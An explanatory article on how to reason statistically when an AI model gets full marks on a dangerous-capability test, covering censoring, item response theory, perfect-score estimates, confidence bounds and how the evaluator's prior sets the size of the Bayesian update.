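# Inference from ceiling effects on AI capability tests

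## Background: capability ladders, thresholds and ceilings

A dangerous-capability test is a set of tasks that a developer or outside evaluator gives an AI model to find out whether it could help cause severe harm. Sometimes a model passes every task. The evaluator then knows roughly the minimum the model can do, but not the maximum. Judging how much this result should raise the probability that the model has become dangerous is a problem of statistical inference.

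### Thresholds and early warnings

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. It lists the usual concerns, which are that a model could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research on its own. Developers test for these abilities because the results inform decisions about safeguards and further development.

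Capability thresholds link test results to decisions. Each is a stated level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A companion report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes this structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model has the ability, the developer must show that its safeguards suffice before going on. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for the ability to significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

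These definitions are hard to test because they concern what would happen in the world. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on some credible route to harm. No evaluator can fully test whether it would. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

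Evaluators test stand-ins for a dangerous skill, often called precursors, which are skills a model would need on the way to it. They commonly group the tasks by rising difficulty. Such a test is a ladder, each group of tasks is a rung, and passing every task on the top rung is full marks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks that range from "technical non-expert" to "expert". AISI reports that on its cyber tests the best models moved from apprentice-level tasks in 2023, which call for less than a year of experience, to their first expert-level tasks in 2025, which typically call for ten years or more.

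A single pass-or-fail test at the threshold would give no warning that a model was approaching it. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted a continuous and evenly spaced measure, so that developers could see how close a model was and forecast when the next one would arrive. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the same reason for its "early warning evaluations", which it planned to run often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. In its current framework, Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level and calls the gap a safety buffer. If a model reaches the alert threshold but staff judge it still far from the critical level, they may move the alert threshold.

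The standard way to read a ladder is to plot a model's success rate against task difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100%, drops through a middle zone and ends near zero. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the AI security firm Irregular, defines a model's capability level as the difficulty at which the curve falls through a preset rate, such as 10%. METR's time horizon is similar: it is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Neither method can place a model that gets full marks, because its success rate never drops to the chosen rate on the tasks tested.

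How steeply the curve falls also matters. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates test-takers' ability and tasks' difficulty together from passes and failures. Many of these models also give each task a discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability near the task's difficulty. If discrimination is high, an AI model slightly below the task's difficulty nearly always fails and one slightly above it nearly always passes, whereas if it is low, the two have similar pass rates.

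### Ruling out and ruling in

Ruling a threshold out means showing that a model is below it, and ruling it in means showing that the model is above it. Precursor tasks are much more useful for ruling thresholds out. If every model with a dangerous capability can also do an easier task, then a model that cannot do the easier task lacks that capability. But a model that can do the easier task may still lack the dangerous capability.

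Developers' practice follows this logic. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which test for skills that experts believe an attacker would need to cause severe harm. A model that lacks one of these skills can count as low-risk. A model that passes all the tests isn't automatically considered dangerous, but the developer may add precautionary safeguards or move on to a more realistic test that simulates a large part of the attack. Saturated benchmarks don't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous, as Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* put it, but developers then have to find another way to show that it isn't. For example, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, although the model had roughly saturated the benchmark tasks meant to rule this out.

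Using a failed test to rule out a dangerous ability also has weaknesses. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests establish only lower bounds on ability, since a failure may reflect the evaluator's poor technique. Their best example is a benchmark of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that precursor abilities must appear before dangerous ones. The gap may be smaller than the testing schedule assumes, or a single advance may bring both at once.

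Both objections are sound, so failure on an easy task is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears, though it still has some value. For misuse, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge, evaluators need only be better than attackers at eliciting the ability, which is demanding but possible in principle. The objections also don't strengthen the inference from full marks to danger. Full marks remove a reason to think the model is safe, but concluding that it is dangerous requires other evidence.

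### Ceiling effects, censoring and truncation

A ceiling effect is the loss of information that occurs when ability exceeds what a test can measure. The same problem occurs in an income survey whose top box is "$100,000 or more". If five households with incomes of $40,000, $60,000, $90,000, $130,000 and $700,000 respond, the last two tick the same box. Their answers are censored observations, which show only that the true value lies beyond some limit. An analyst who knew the three lower incomes exactly and entered the other two as $100,000 would get a mean of $78,000, when the true mean is $204,000.

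Truncation leaves cases beyond a limit out of the data entirely. Suppose the survey firm had drawn its sample from a list that left out everyone earning $100,000 or more. The two richest households would be missing, the mean of the remaining three would be about $63,000, and the analyst could not tell from the data that richer households exist. With censoring, such cases are recorded at the limit, so the analyst at least knows how many lie beyond it.

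A full score is a censored observation, because the model is in the data but its score is capped at the test's limit. Dropping every such model from a chart of progress would truncate the data and make progress look slower than it was. An evaluator can misread a full score by recording the top rung as the model's ability, or by assuming that the ability is far above it. Similarly, a household that ticks "$100,000 or more" on an income survey may earn $700,000, but most such households don't, and the tick alone can't show whether this one does.

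### Saturation

A single model can reach the ceiling of a test on which its rivals still struggle, whereas saturation involves the whole leading group. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the top-performing models. It requires these models' scores to be statistically alike and to be approaching the highest level the benchmark appears to allow.

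Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated if models' scores are similar but not near the maximum. Five models scoring around 40% would be an example, and a better model could spread the scores out again. The distinction matters for questions about a danger threshold because failures are evidence about how high a model's ability goes, and models scoring 40% have many recorded failures while those near the maximum have almost none.

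One study measured how common the problem is across 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divided the gap between the first and fifth best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R. It then computed an index, exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as they separate. The index was at least 0.7 on 29 benchmarks, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those 29.

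"Nearly half" is therefore a fair headline, but an approximate one. The index measures only how close the scores are, so the 29 can include benchmarks on which progress has stagnated. It also treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which widens the margin of error and makes ties more common. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category on a five-level scale from "very low" to "very high". The sample also consists of benchmarks in general use, few of which test for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that leading models are rapidly outpacing older tests of hacking skill, and quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to be hard for years "are saturated in months".

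Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, as one would expect if small tests cannot detect small differences. This finding matters for capability ladders because the top rung often has only a handful of tasks.

### Odds and Bayes factors

The standard tool for weighing such a result is Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability one gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability after. The arithmetic is simplest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then:

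posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

A new neighbour has, say, a 20% prior probability of speaking fluent Italian. The neighbour orders dinner in Italian without a mistake. A fluent speaker would manage this 96% of the time, and perhaps 24% of people who aren't fluent would too, having learned the phrases for a holiday. The Bayes factor is 96/24, or 4, so the odds of fluency rise from 1:4 to 1:1, and the posterior probability is 50%.

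Now suppose the neighbour had stumbled. Fluent speakers stumble 4% of the time and the others 76%, so the Bayes factor is 4/76, or 1/19, and the probability of fluency drops from 20% to about 1.3%. A stumble divides the odds of fluency by 19, while a successful dinner order multiplies them by only 4. The easy test is better at ruling out the harder skill than at ruling it in, because almost everyone who has the skill passes, but so do a good many people who lack it.

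The neighbour is either fluent or not, but a model's ability can lie anywhere on a scale. The evidence therefore has a likelihood at each point on the scale, which is the probability of the observed result if the model had exactly that ability. The Bayes factor for "above the threshold" against "below it" is the ratio of the average likelihoods on the two sides, with each ability weighted by how plausible it was before the result was seen.

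### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented test with three rungs of five tasks each. The tasks take a human expert 1 hour on the bottom rung, 4 hours on the middle one and 16 hours on the top one. The capability threshold is a 50% time horizon of 64 hours, meaning that a model at the threshold would complete half of all tasks that take an expert 64 hours, or eight working days.

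Ability and difficulty share one scale, which counts doublings of task length from one hour. A 4-hour task has a difficulty of 2, and a 16-hour task has a difficulty of 4. A model with an ability of 4 therefore has an even chance of succeeding at a 16-hour task.

| | Expert hours | Doublings of one hour | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom rung | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Middle rung | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
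| Top rung | 16 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Capability threshold | 64 | 6 | none | – |

The threshold is tidier than real ones, which developers mostly state in words. The thin top rung is realistic. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take an expert 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it attached a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

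In the example, the model passes all fifteen tasks. The test has no tasks in the two doublings between the top rung and the threshold. A model with a horizon of 40 hours, which is below the threshold, could produce this record, and so could one with a horizon of 400 hours.

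## What full marks on the hardest tasks establish

An evaluator can use the test alone to work out how likely the running example's record would be at each possible level of ability, without any prior view of how capable the model is.

### A hard ceiling

Suppose for the moment that a test censors ability as the income survey censored incomes, measuring it exactly up to some limit and recording anything higher as the limit:

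recorded score = the smaller of true ability and the limit

The standard treatment of such data in economics goes back to Tobin's *Estimation of relationships for limited dependent variables* (1958). Tobin was studying household spending on durable goods, which can't fall below zero. Some households had spent nothing, and these zeros distort an ordinary straight-line fit of spending against income. According to Amemiya's *Tobit Models* (1982), Tobin assumed that each household has a desired level of spending, which can be negative. A household that bought something enters the likelihood through the probability density of the exact amount it spent. A household that bought nothing enters through the total probability that its desired spending was at or below zero, because nobody observed how far below it was.

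Tobin's limit was a floor, but the same reasoning works upside down for a ceiling. For a single AI model that scores at the limit, it gives:

likelihood = 0 if ability is below the limit, and 1 if ability is at or above it

If the top rung in the running example were a hard ceiling at 16 hours, full marks would eliminate every horizon shorter than that. Horizons of 16, 40, 64 and 400 hours would all have a likelihood of 1, so someone who thought 40 hours twice as probable as 400 before the test should still think so afterwards. The probability that the model has crossed the 64-hour threshold would rise, but only because horizons shorter than 16 hours had been ruled out.

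Statisticians do sometimes estimate how far beyond a limit the true values lie, using other data about the same people or things. UCLA OARC's *tobit models*, a statistics tutorial, uses invented data on 200 students who took an aptitude test with a maximum score of 800. Those who answered everything correctly all got 800, although they probably weren't equally able. The tutorial fits Tobin's model to the aptitude scores, using each student's reading score, maths score and type of school programme. For a student on the academic programme with a reading score of 76 and a maths score of 75, the highest of each in the data, the fitted equation predicts an aptitude of about 858.

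The extra 58 points come from the other two tests and from assuming that the relationship among students below 800 continues above it. The score of 800 sets only a lower limit. An evaluator who wants to place an AI model above a ceiling also needs other data, such as results on other tests or from earlier models, and an assumption that connects those data to the ability in question.

### Tasks passed with some probability

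Real tasks don't have a hard ceiling. A model slightly too weak for a task may get lucky, and a stronger one may slip. Item response theory usually describes this with a logistic curve, which Briggs uses in the online textbook chapter *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT*:

chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a, the discrimination, sets how steep the curve is. METR's time horizons use the same curve, with the logarithm of human working time in place of difficulty (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

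In the running example, we set a to 1 for now, so each doubling of the model's horizon multiplies its odds of passing a given task by e, about 2.7. If the five top-rung tasks are independent, the chance of full marks is the chance of passing any single one, raised to the fifth power.

| Model's time horizon | Ability (doublings of one hour) | Chance of passing one 16-hour task | Chance of passing all five |
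|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 50% | 3% |
| 32 hours | 5 | 73% | 21% |
| 64 hours (the threshold) | 6 | 88% | 53% |
| 128 hours | 7 | 95% | 78% |
| 256 hours | 8 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,024 hours | 10 | 99.8% | 99% |

The last column shows the likelihood of full marks. Adding the ten easier tasks changes it little at the higher abilities. For example, a model exactly at the threshold has a 48% chance of passing all fifteen tasks, compared with 53% for the five hardest alone.

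A model with an 8-hour horizon could get full marks, but only about once in 700 attempts. Full marks also give some information about horizons beyond 16 hours, the top level of the test, because the probability of getting them keeps rising for a while above that level. A model with a 40-hour horizon would get full marks 31% of the time and one with a 400-hour horizon 95% of the time, so the result favours 400 hours over 40 by about three to one.

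Full marks do little to distinguish one high ability from another. Going from 256 hours to 1,024 raises the likelihood of full marks only from 91% to 99%. A model exactly at the threshold already has a 53% chance of full marks, and no probability can exceed 100%, so the result can't favour any higher ability over that one by more than 1.9 to 1. These figures depend on the steepness of the curve, but the likelihood levels off for any curve of this shape.

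### The infinite estimate

The usual way to turn test results into a single number is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed results most probable. With full marks on every rung, this method gives no estimate because the likelihood has no maximum. It rises all the way down the last column of the table and would keep rising however many rows one added.

The algebra shows why. As ability increases, the logarithm of the likelihood changes at a rate of

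a × the sum, over all tasks, of (result − chance of passing)

where the result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. At the best estimate this sum is zero, because the surprising passes balance the surprising failures. If the model passed everything, each term is 1 minus a chance that is always below 1. Every term is positive, the sum never reaches zero, and a higher ability always fits slightly better. Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory* (2001) accordingly gives the estimate for an all-correct paper as positive infinity. When Briggs scored 1,500 Colorado students on 31 maths questions this way, two had answered everything correctly and the software returned "Inf" for them.

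If the model in the running example had failed one of the hardest tasks and passed the other fourteen tasks, its maximum-likelihood horizon would have been about 48 hours, which is below the threshold. Passing that task as well makes the estimate infinite.

The estimate jumps to infinity because there are no failures to pull it down. Passing all the tasks on a test of five one-minute tasks would give the same infinite estimate, so the jump shouldn't be read as a discovery about the model.

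### How psychometricians score a perfect paper

Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, thought the sensible response to a perfect score was to "give harder items". But schools must sometimes record a number for a pupil they can't test again, so Wright also offered a way to get one. The examiner states a prior belief about the pupil's ability as an imaginary test on which the pupil got half the questions right. Adding the imaginary results to the real ones makes the combined score less than perfect, so the estimate of the pupil's ability becomes finite.

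Wright's default was to add one imaginary question of average difficulty, counted as half passed and half failed. On tests of at least 25 questions, this put a perfect score about 0.8 units above a score with one mistake. The shorter test in the running example gives nearly the same gap. Its average task takes 4 hours, so the imaginary task does too, and the model's ability is estimated as the level at which it would be expected to pass 15.5 of the 16 tasks. That ability corresponds to a horizon of 84 hours, 0.8 doublings above the 48 hours for a model with one failure.

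The estimate of 84 hours looks usable, and it is above the threshold. Wright also considered a stronger belief, worth two tasks instead of one. Adding two imaginary tasks, one passed and one failed, lowers the estimate for the same perfect record to 50 hours, which is below the threshold. The model and the test are the same in both cases, so whether the estimate is above the threshold depends on whether the evaluator's belief counts as one task or two.

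Psychometricians have a reason for keeping ability estimates for perfect scores close to the top of the test. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, a practitioners' note on the Rasch model (a simple form of item response theory), argues that nobody would have given the person this test without thinking it suitable, so a perfect score implies an ability "only slightly out of the measurement range". This argument is reasonable for a school exam, which teachers choose to suit the class, but much weaker for AI models. An evaluator may well use a capability ladder because it is the hardest one available, and in that case the choice is poor evidence that the model's ability lies near the top rung.

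Warm (1989), in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation of Ability in Item Response Theory*, estimates ability without requiring a prior belief from the examiner. Maximum likelihood is biased on short tests, and Warm's method multiplies the likelihood by a weight that removes the largest part of the bias. For the curve used here, the weight is the square root of the test's information, which measures how precisely the test locates ability at each point on the scale. The information shrinks towards zero far above the hardest task, which keeps the estimate from rising without limit. Magis and Verhelst (2016), in *On the Finiteness of the Weighted Likelihood Estimator of Ability*, proved that the estimate is finite for every pattern of passes and failures, whatever the number or difficulty of the questions.

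In the running example, Warm's estimate is about 92 hours. Two evaluators with different opinions will get the same number, which is an advantage. But because the number comes from the test's design, every model that passes all fifteen tasks gets 92 hours, whether its true horizon is 40 hours or 4,000. This does little harm in a large survey of pupils, where perfect papers are rare and the goal is to estimate averages. The estimate is a poor basis for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold above every task on the test.

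### A lower bound on the pass rate

Full marks do support a firm statement about the tasks at the top of the ladder. Let p be the model's pass rate on tasks like these, and suppose that it has passed all k of the ones it tried. If the tasks are independent, the chance of this is p multiplied by itself k times, or p^k. A low p makes such a run of passes very unlikely. The conventional 95% lower bound is the value of p at which the chance falls to exactly 5%:

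p^k = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/k)

If a model passes every task, the 95% lower confidence bound on its pass rate is 55% for five tasks, 74% for ten and 86% for twenty. To show a pass rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level, the evaluator would need 59 passes without a failure, and 299 to show at least 99%.

The bound is one-sided because a perfect record gives no reason to exclude any high pass rate, including 100%. It means that a model with a true rate below 55% would pass five out of five less than 5% of the time. Saying that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being above 55% would require a prior.

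The figure is only 55%, even though the model has never failed, because five tasks is a small sample. A model with a pass rate of 87%, which fails about one task in eight, gets five out of five about half the time.

Counting all fifteen passes in the running example would raise the bound to 82%, but that bound applies to the average success rate on an equal mix of one-hour, four-hour and 16-hour tasks. The model's success rate on the 16-hour tasks alone could be much lower than that average.

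For the same reason, none of these bounds applies to tasks harder than the hardest ones tested. The five passes were all on 16-hour tasks, so p is the pass rate only for tasks of that length. Two models might both pass 90% of 16-hour tasks while one passes most 64-hour tasks and the other almost none, depending on how steeply success falls with difficulty. Even two hundred passes on 16-hour tasks would only give a more precise estimate of p, and wouldn't show how a model does on longer tasks.

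An evaluator who assumes the logistic curve can convert the bound into a time horizon. With a discrimination of 1, a 55% pass rate on 16-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 18 hours, well short of the 64-hour threshold. The conversion also assumes that task length still tracks difficulty beyond the longest tasks in the test, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why longer tasks must follow the pattern of shorter ones.

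### Why repeated runs add little

Language models give different answers on different attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times. If the model in the running example passed all five top-rung tasks on each of four runs, it would have twenty passes, but on only five different tasks. That doesn't justify putting k = 20 into the formula and reporting a bound of 86%.

It is a mistake to treat repeated runs of one task as independent evidence about other tasks of the same length. Suppose a model always solves half of all 16-hour tasks and never solves the rest, for a pass rate of 50%. An evaluator picks one task at random and runs it twenty times. There is a 50% chance that the model passes every time. If the runs were independent evidence about 16-hour tasks in general, the chance would be about one in a million. If it does pass every time, the nineteen extra runs show only that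 the model is reliable on this task.

METR's data give some support to this. Nguyen and Fithian analysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks, where each model typically attempted a task several times. In 83% of these sets of runs, the model passed every time or failed every time. If each run had been an independent draw at the success rate that the logistic curve predicts for tasks of that length, the figure would have been about 60%.

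The gap arises because the time a task takes a human only partly predicts whether a given AI model can do it. The AI model may do well on one 16-hour task but nearly always get a step wrong in another. Nguyen and Fithian therefore built a statistical model in which tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, and in which runs of the same task by the same AI model are correlated. When there are many such runs, the statistical model gives each one less weight because they "carry redundant information".

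The size of this correlation determines how much repetition should raise the bound. Four runs on each of five tasks would justify the full 86% if there were no correlation, but only 55% if the correlation were perfect, because the extra runs would then add nothing. An illustrative correlation of 0.5 gives 74% under the form of dependence that Nguyen and Fithian use. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can safely claim only 55%, provided the five tasks are independent of each other.

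Results on different tasks may not be independent. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and a model that can do one task in a family is more likely to be able to do the others. METR therefore gives large families less weight. If all five top-rung tasks came from one family, five passes could provide little more evidence than one, and a single pass gives a lower bound of only 5% on the success rate. An evaluator who can do twenty runs and wants to know how a model does on 16-hour tasks should use twenty unrelated tasks.

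## How the prior sets the size of the update

Two evaluators can see the same perfect record and disagree widely about whether the model has crossed the threshold. They may have started from different odds. They may also disagree about how much the record should change those odds, because its Bayes factor depends on what each evaluator already believed about models above and below the threshold.

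### The cap on the Bayes factor

Let π be the prior probability that the model is above the threshold. Let A be the chance that a model above it gets full marks, and B the chance that a model below it does. Before the test, the probability that the model is above the threshold and gets full marks is π × A. The probability that it is below the threshold and gets full marks is (1 − π) × B. Once the full marks are in, only these two possibilities remain, and dividing one by the other gives the odds:

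posterior odds = (A / B) × π / (1 − π)

The last term is the prior odds, so A/B is the Bayes factor. A is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/B, however reliably dangerous models pass the test.

The update in the example of the Italian-speaking neighbour was close to this cap. If 24% of people who aren't fluent can order dinner without a mistake, a perfect order can multiply the odds of fluency by at most 4.2, and in that example it multiplied them by 4. For an AI model with a 10% prior probability of being above the threshold, the cap works out as follows.

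| Chance that a model below the threshold gets full marks | Largest possible Bayes factor | Highest possible posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 18% |
| 25% | 4 | 31% |
| 10% | 10 | 53% |
| 5% | 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 92% |

An evaluator who wants full marks to count for more has to make them rarer among models below the threshold, usually by adding harder tasks. In *Bayes Factors*, a much-used review of the method, Kass and Raftery (1995) roughly rate a factor between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention", one from 3 to 20 as positive evidence, and one from 20 to 150 as strong. If a third of below-threshold models can get full marks, the factor is at most 3, so full marks are never worth more than a bare mention. For full marks to be strong evidence, at most one in twenty below-threshold models can get them.

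B is an average over all abilities below the threshold, weighted by the prior, so the Bayes factor itself depends on the prior. Kass and Raftery regard the need for such a prior as both good and bad, because the prior lets the analyst include outside information but is hard to set when there is little of it.

### The running example with a hard ceiling

Suppose again that the top rung is a hard ceiling at 16 hours. Before the test, the evaluator's best guess is a horizon of 8 hours, which is an ability of 3 on the scale of doublings. The evaluator's uncertainty is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 doublings, or a factor of four, so the evaluator is about 68% confident that the horizon is between 2 and 32 hours.

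This prior divides the possibilities into three groups:

- a 69.1% chance that the horizon is below 16 hours
- a 24.2% chance that it is between 16 and 64 hours
- a 6.7% chance that it is 64 hours or more, which puts the model over the threshold

A perfect score rules out the horizons below 16 hours and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is then 6.7 / (24.2 + 6.7), or about 22%.

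The Bayes factor gives the same answer. Of the 93.3% of prior probability below the threshold, 24.2 points belong to models that get full marks, so B is 26%. Every model above the threshold gets full marks, so A is 1 and the factor reaches its cap of 1/0.26, or 3.9. This raises the odds that a model is above the threshold from about 1:14 to about 1:3.6.

Changing the evaluator's prior while keeping the test and the result the same gives very different answers.

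| Best guess before the test | Standard deviation (doublings) | Chance of full marks | Above the threshold, before | Above the threshold, after | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1 | 16% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 6.3 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 31% | 6.7% | 22% | 3.9 |
| 8 hours | 3 | 37% | 16% | 43% | 4.0 |
| 32 hours | 2 | 69% | 31% | 45% | 1.8 |

The narrowest prior produces the largest Bayes factor and the smallest posterior. An evaluator with this prior thought it unlikely that the horizon would reach even 16 hours, so full marks are surprising and raise the odds sharply. But the threshold is three standard deviations above the evaluator's best guess, and the simplest explanation for full marks is a horizon a little over 16 hours. Both figures are needed, because the factor of 6.3 alone would make the result sound alarming and the posterior of 0.9% alone would hide that the odds had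 risen sixfold.

Widening the prior from 2 to 3 doublings hardly changes the factor, but it nearly doubles the posterior probability above 64 hours, because the wider prior already put more probability there.

### An expected ceiling is weak evidence

The evaluator whose best guess was 32 hours ends with the highest probability in the table, 45%, but learned the least from the result. Most of that 45% was there before the test. This evaluator had given full marks a 69% chance, and a result that someone already expects can't change their mind much.

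The general rule follows from Bayes' theorem. The posterior probability of being above the threshold is π × A divided by the overall probability of full marks, and since A is at most 1:

posterior probability ≤ prior probability / probability of full marks

With a hard ceiling, the probability of danger after a model gets full marks equals the prior probability of danger divided by the prior probability of full marks. If those priors are 31% and 69%, the result is 45%. If they are 6.7% and 31%, it is 22%. If an evaluator was already 90% sure that the model would get full marks, seeing it do so can raise a 10% probability of danger only to about 11%.

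The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the same principle with the 1919 eclipse. General relativity entailed that the Sun bends starlight, which few physicists expected to see, so the observation counted heavily in the theory's favour. Likewise, under a hard ceiling, having crossed the threshold entails full marks. But by the time a developer runs an old test on a new model, everyone may expect full marks, so the result would be less surprising than the eclipse observation was.

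A forecast for Claude Mythos Preview shows how a result at a test's ceiling can be expected in advance. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, compared METR's time horizons with models' combined scores on other benchmarks and predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos. METR's own estimate, as The Decoder reported it, was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That is at the edge of METR's range, though Mythos had not passed every task. Anyone who accepted Donahue's forecast would have given a result of 16 hours or more about even odds. If a test had a hard ceiling at 16 hours and a model had an even chance of full marks, full marks could at most double the probability that the model had crossed a higher threshold.

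To avoid reading too much into an expected result, evaluators can write down the probability they assign to full marks before they run the test. Afterwards, they can easily remember being more surprised than they were.

### Why the result cannot settle a dispute about the region above

Suppose two evaluators both have a best guess of 8 hours for a model's horizon, one with a standard deviation of 2 doublings and the other with 3. The first evaluator's prior implies a 22% chance that the horizon is at least 64 hours if it is at least 16, and the second's implies a 43% chance. The model then gets full marks, which shows only that its horizon is at least 16 hours. Their posterior probabilities that it is at least 64 hours are therefore 22% and 43%, which both could have calculated before the test.

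A hard ceiling leaves the relative probabilities of all horizons above it unchanged, so the posterior there has the same shape as the prior. The test widens the gap between these two evaluators' probabilities that the model has crossed the threshold, from 9 percentage points to 21.

In most statistical problems, enough data eventually brings people with different priors into agreement. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2020) studies an exception, economic models in which several values of an unknown quantity predict exactly the same data. The data can revise an analyst's belief about which group of values contains the truth, but not about where in the group it lies, because the likelihood is flat there. Giacomini and Kitagawa call this part of the prior "unrevisable". A hard ceiling puts all horizons from 16 hours upwards into one such group, so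 a thousand more 16-hour tasks would leave the evaluators at 22% and 43%.

The trouble is that the evidence is indirect, not that there are few tasks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how a model behaves on a set of prompts and finds that a few responses per prompt are enough, without making the estimate more sensitive to the prior. Those responses bear directly on the behavior being estimated, whereas passes on 16-hour tasks bear only indirectly on performance on 64-hour tasks. A real test has a softer ceiling, so its result can slightly reshape beliefs about ability just above the level of its hardest tasks.

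### Heavy tails

The normal distribution has thin tails, so it gives very little probability to values far from the centre. An evaluator who thinks a new training method could produce a sudden leap in ability may prefer a prior with heavier tails. The Cauchy distribution is an extreme example. It is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no finite standard deviation. According to Kass and Raftery, Harold Jeffreys, who developed the Bayes factor in the 1930s, used a Cauchy prior where others would use a normal one.

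A Cauchy prior can closely match the normal prior of the running example over the ordinary range of horizons. Centred on 8 hours and with a suitable width, it gives the same 50% chance that the horizon is between about 3 and 20 hours, and nearly the same chance of full marks (30% against 31%). But before the test it gives a 13% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, twice that of the normal prior, and full marks raise this to 45%, multiplying the odds by 5.3. The difference between the two priors grows at longer horizons.

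| Chance, after full marks, that the horizon is at least | Normal prior | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 64 hours (the threshold) | 22% | 45% |
| 256 hours | 2% | 28% |
| 1,024 hours | 0.08% | 20% |

A task of 1,024 hours is about six months of full-time work for one person. The evaluator with the normal prior dismisses the possibility that the AI can complete a task that long, while the evaluator with the Cauchy prior gives it a one in five chance. We cannot tell from the perfect score which of them is right, because both gave that result almost exactly the same probability in advance.

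*Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008), drawing on the statistician James Berger's work, notes that a prior remains influential when the data point to values in its tail. An evaluator usually picks a normal distribution for convenience and thinks hard only about its centre and width. When a model reaches a ceiling well above the evaluator's best guess, the size of the update depends on the tail, which may be the part of the prior the evaluator thought about least.

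The Cauchy prior is still not the safer choice, because it is symmetrical. Before the test, it also gave a 6% chance to horizons under four minutes, which would be absurd for the successor to a model that handles tasks of several hours. A more credible way to allow for a leap is to keep the normal prior for most cases and set aside a small probability for surprises.

### What can justify a prior

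Training scale is one source of information available before any test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes developers who set their safety buffers in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better methods. Using effective compute treats scale as a stand-in for ability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the link explicit by modelling the time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. An evaluator could use a function like theirs to set the centre of a prior.

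The relationship between training compute and capability changes over time, though. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need about one-sixth of the training compute they needed the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, a given amount of compute achieves what took 36 times as much two years earlier, so a prior based on an old relationship would be much too low.

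Developers have a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this loss can forecast a model's strength at the end of that stage. The loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Tasks on a capability ladder draw on those skills. Training scale can therefore help place the centre of a prior, but gives little support for a narrow one.

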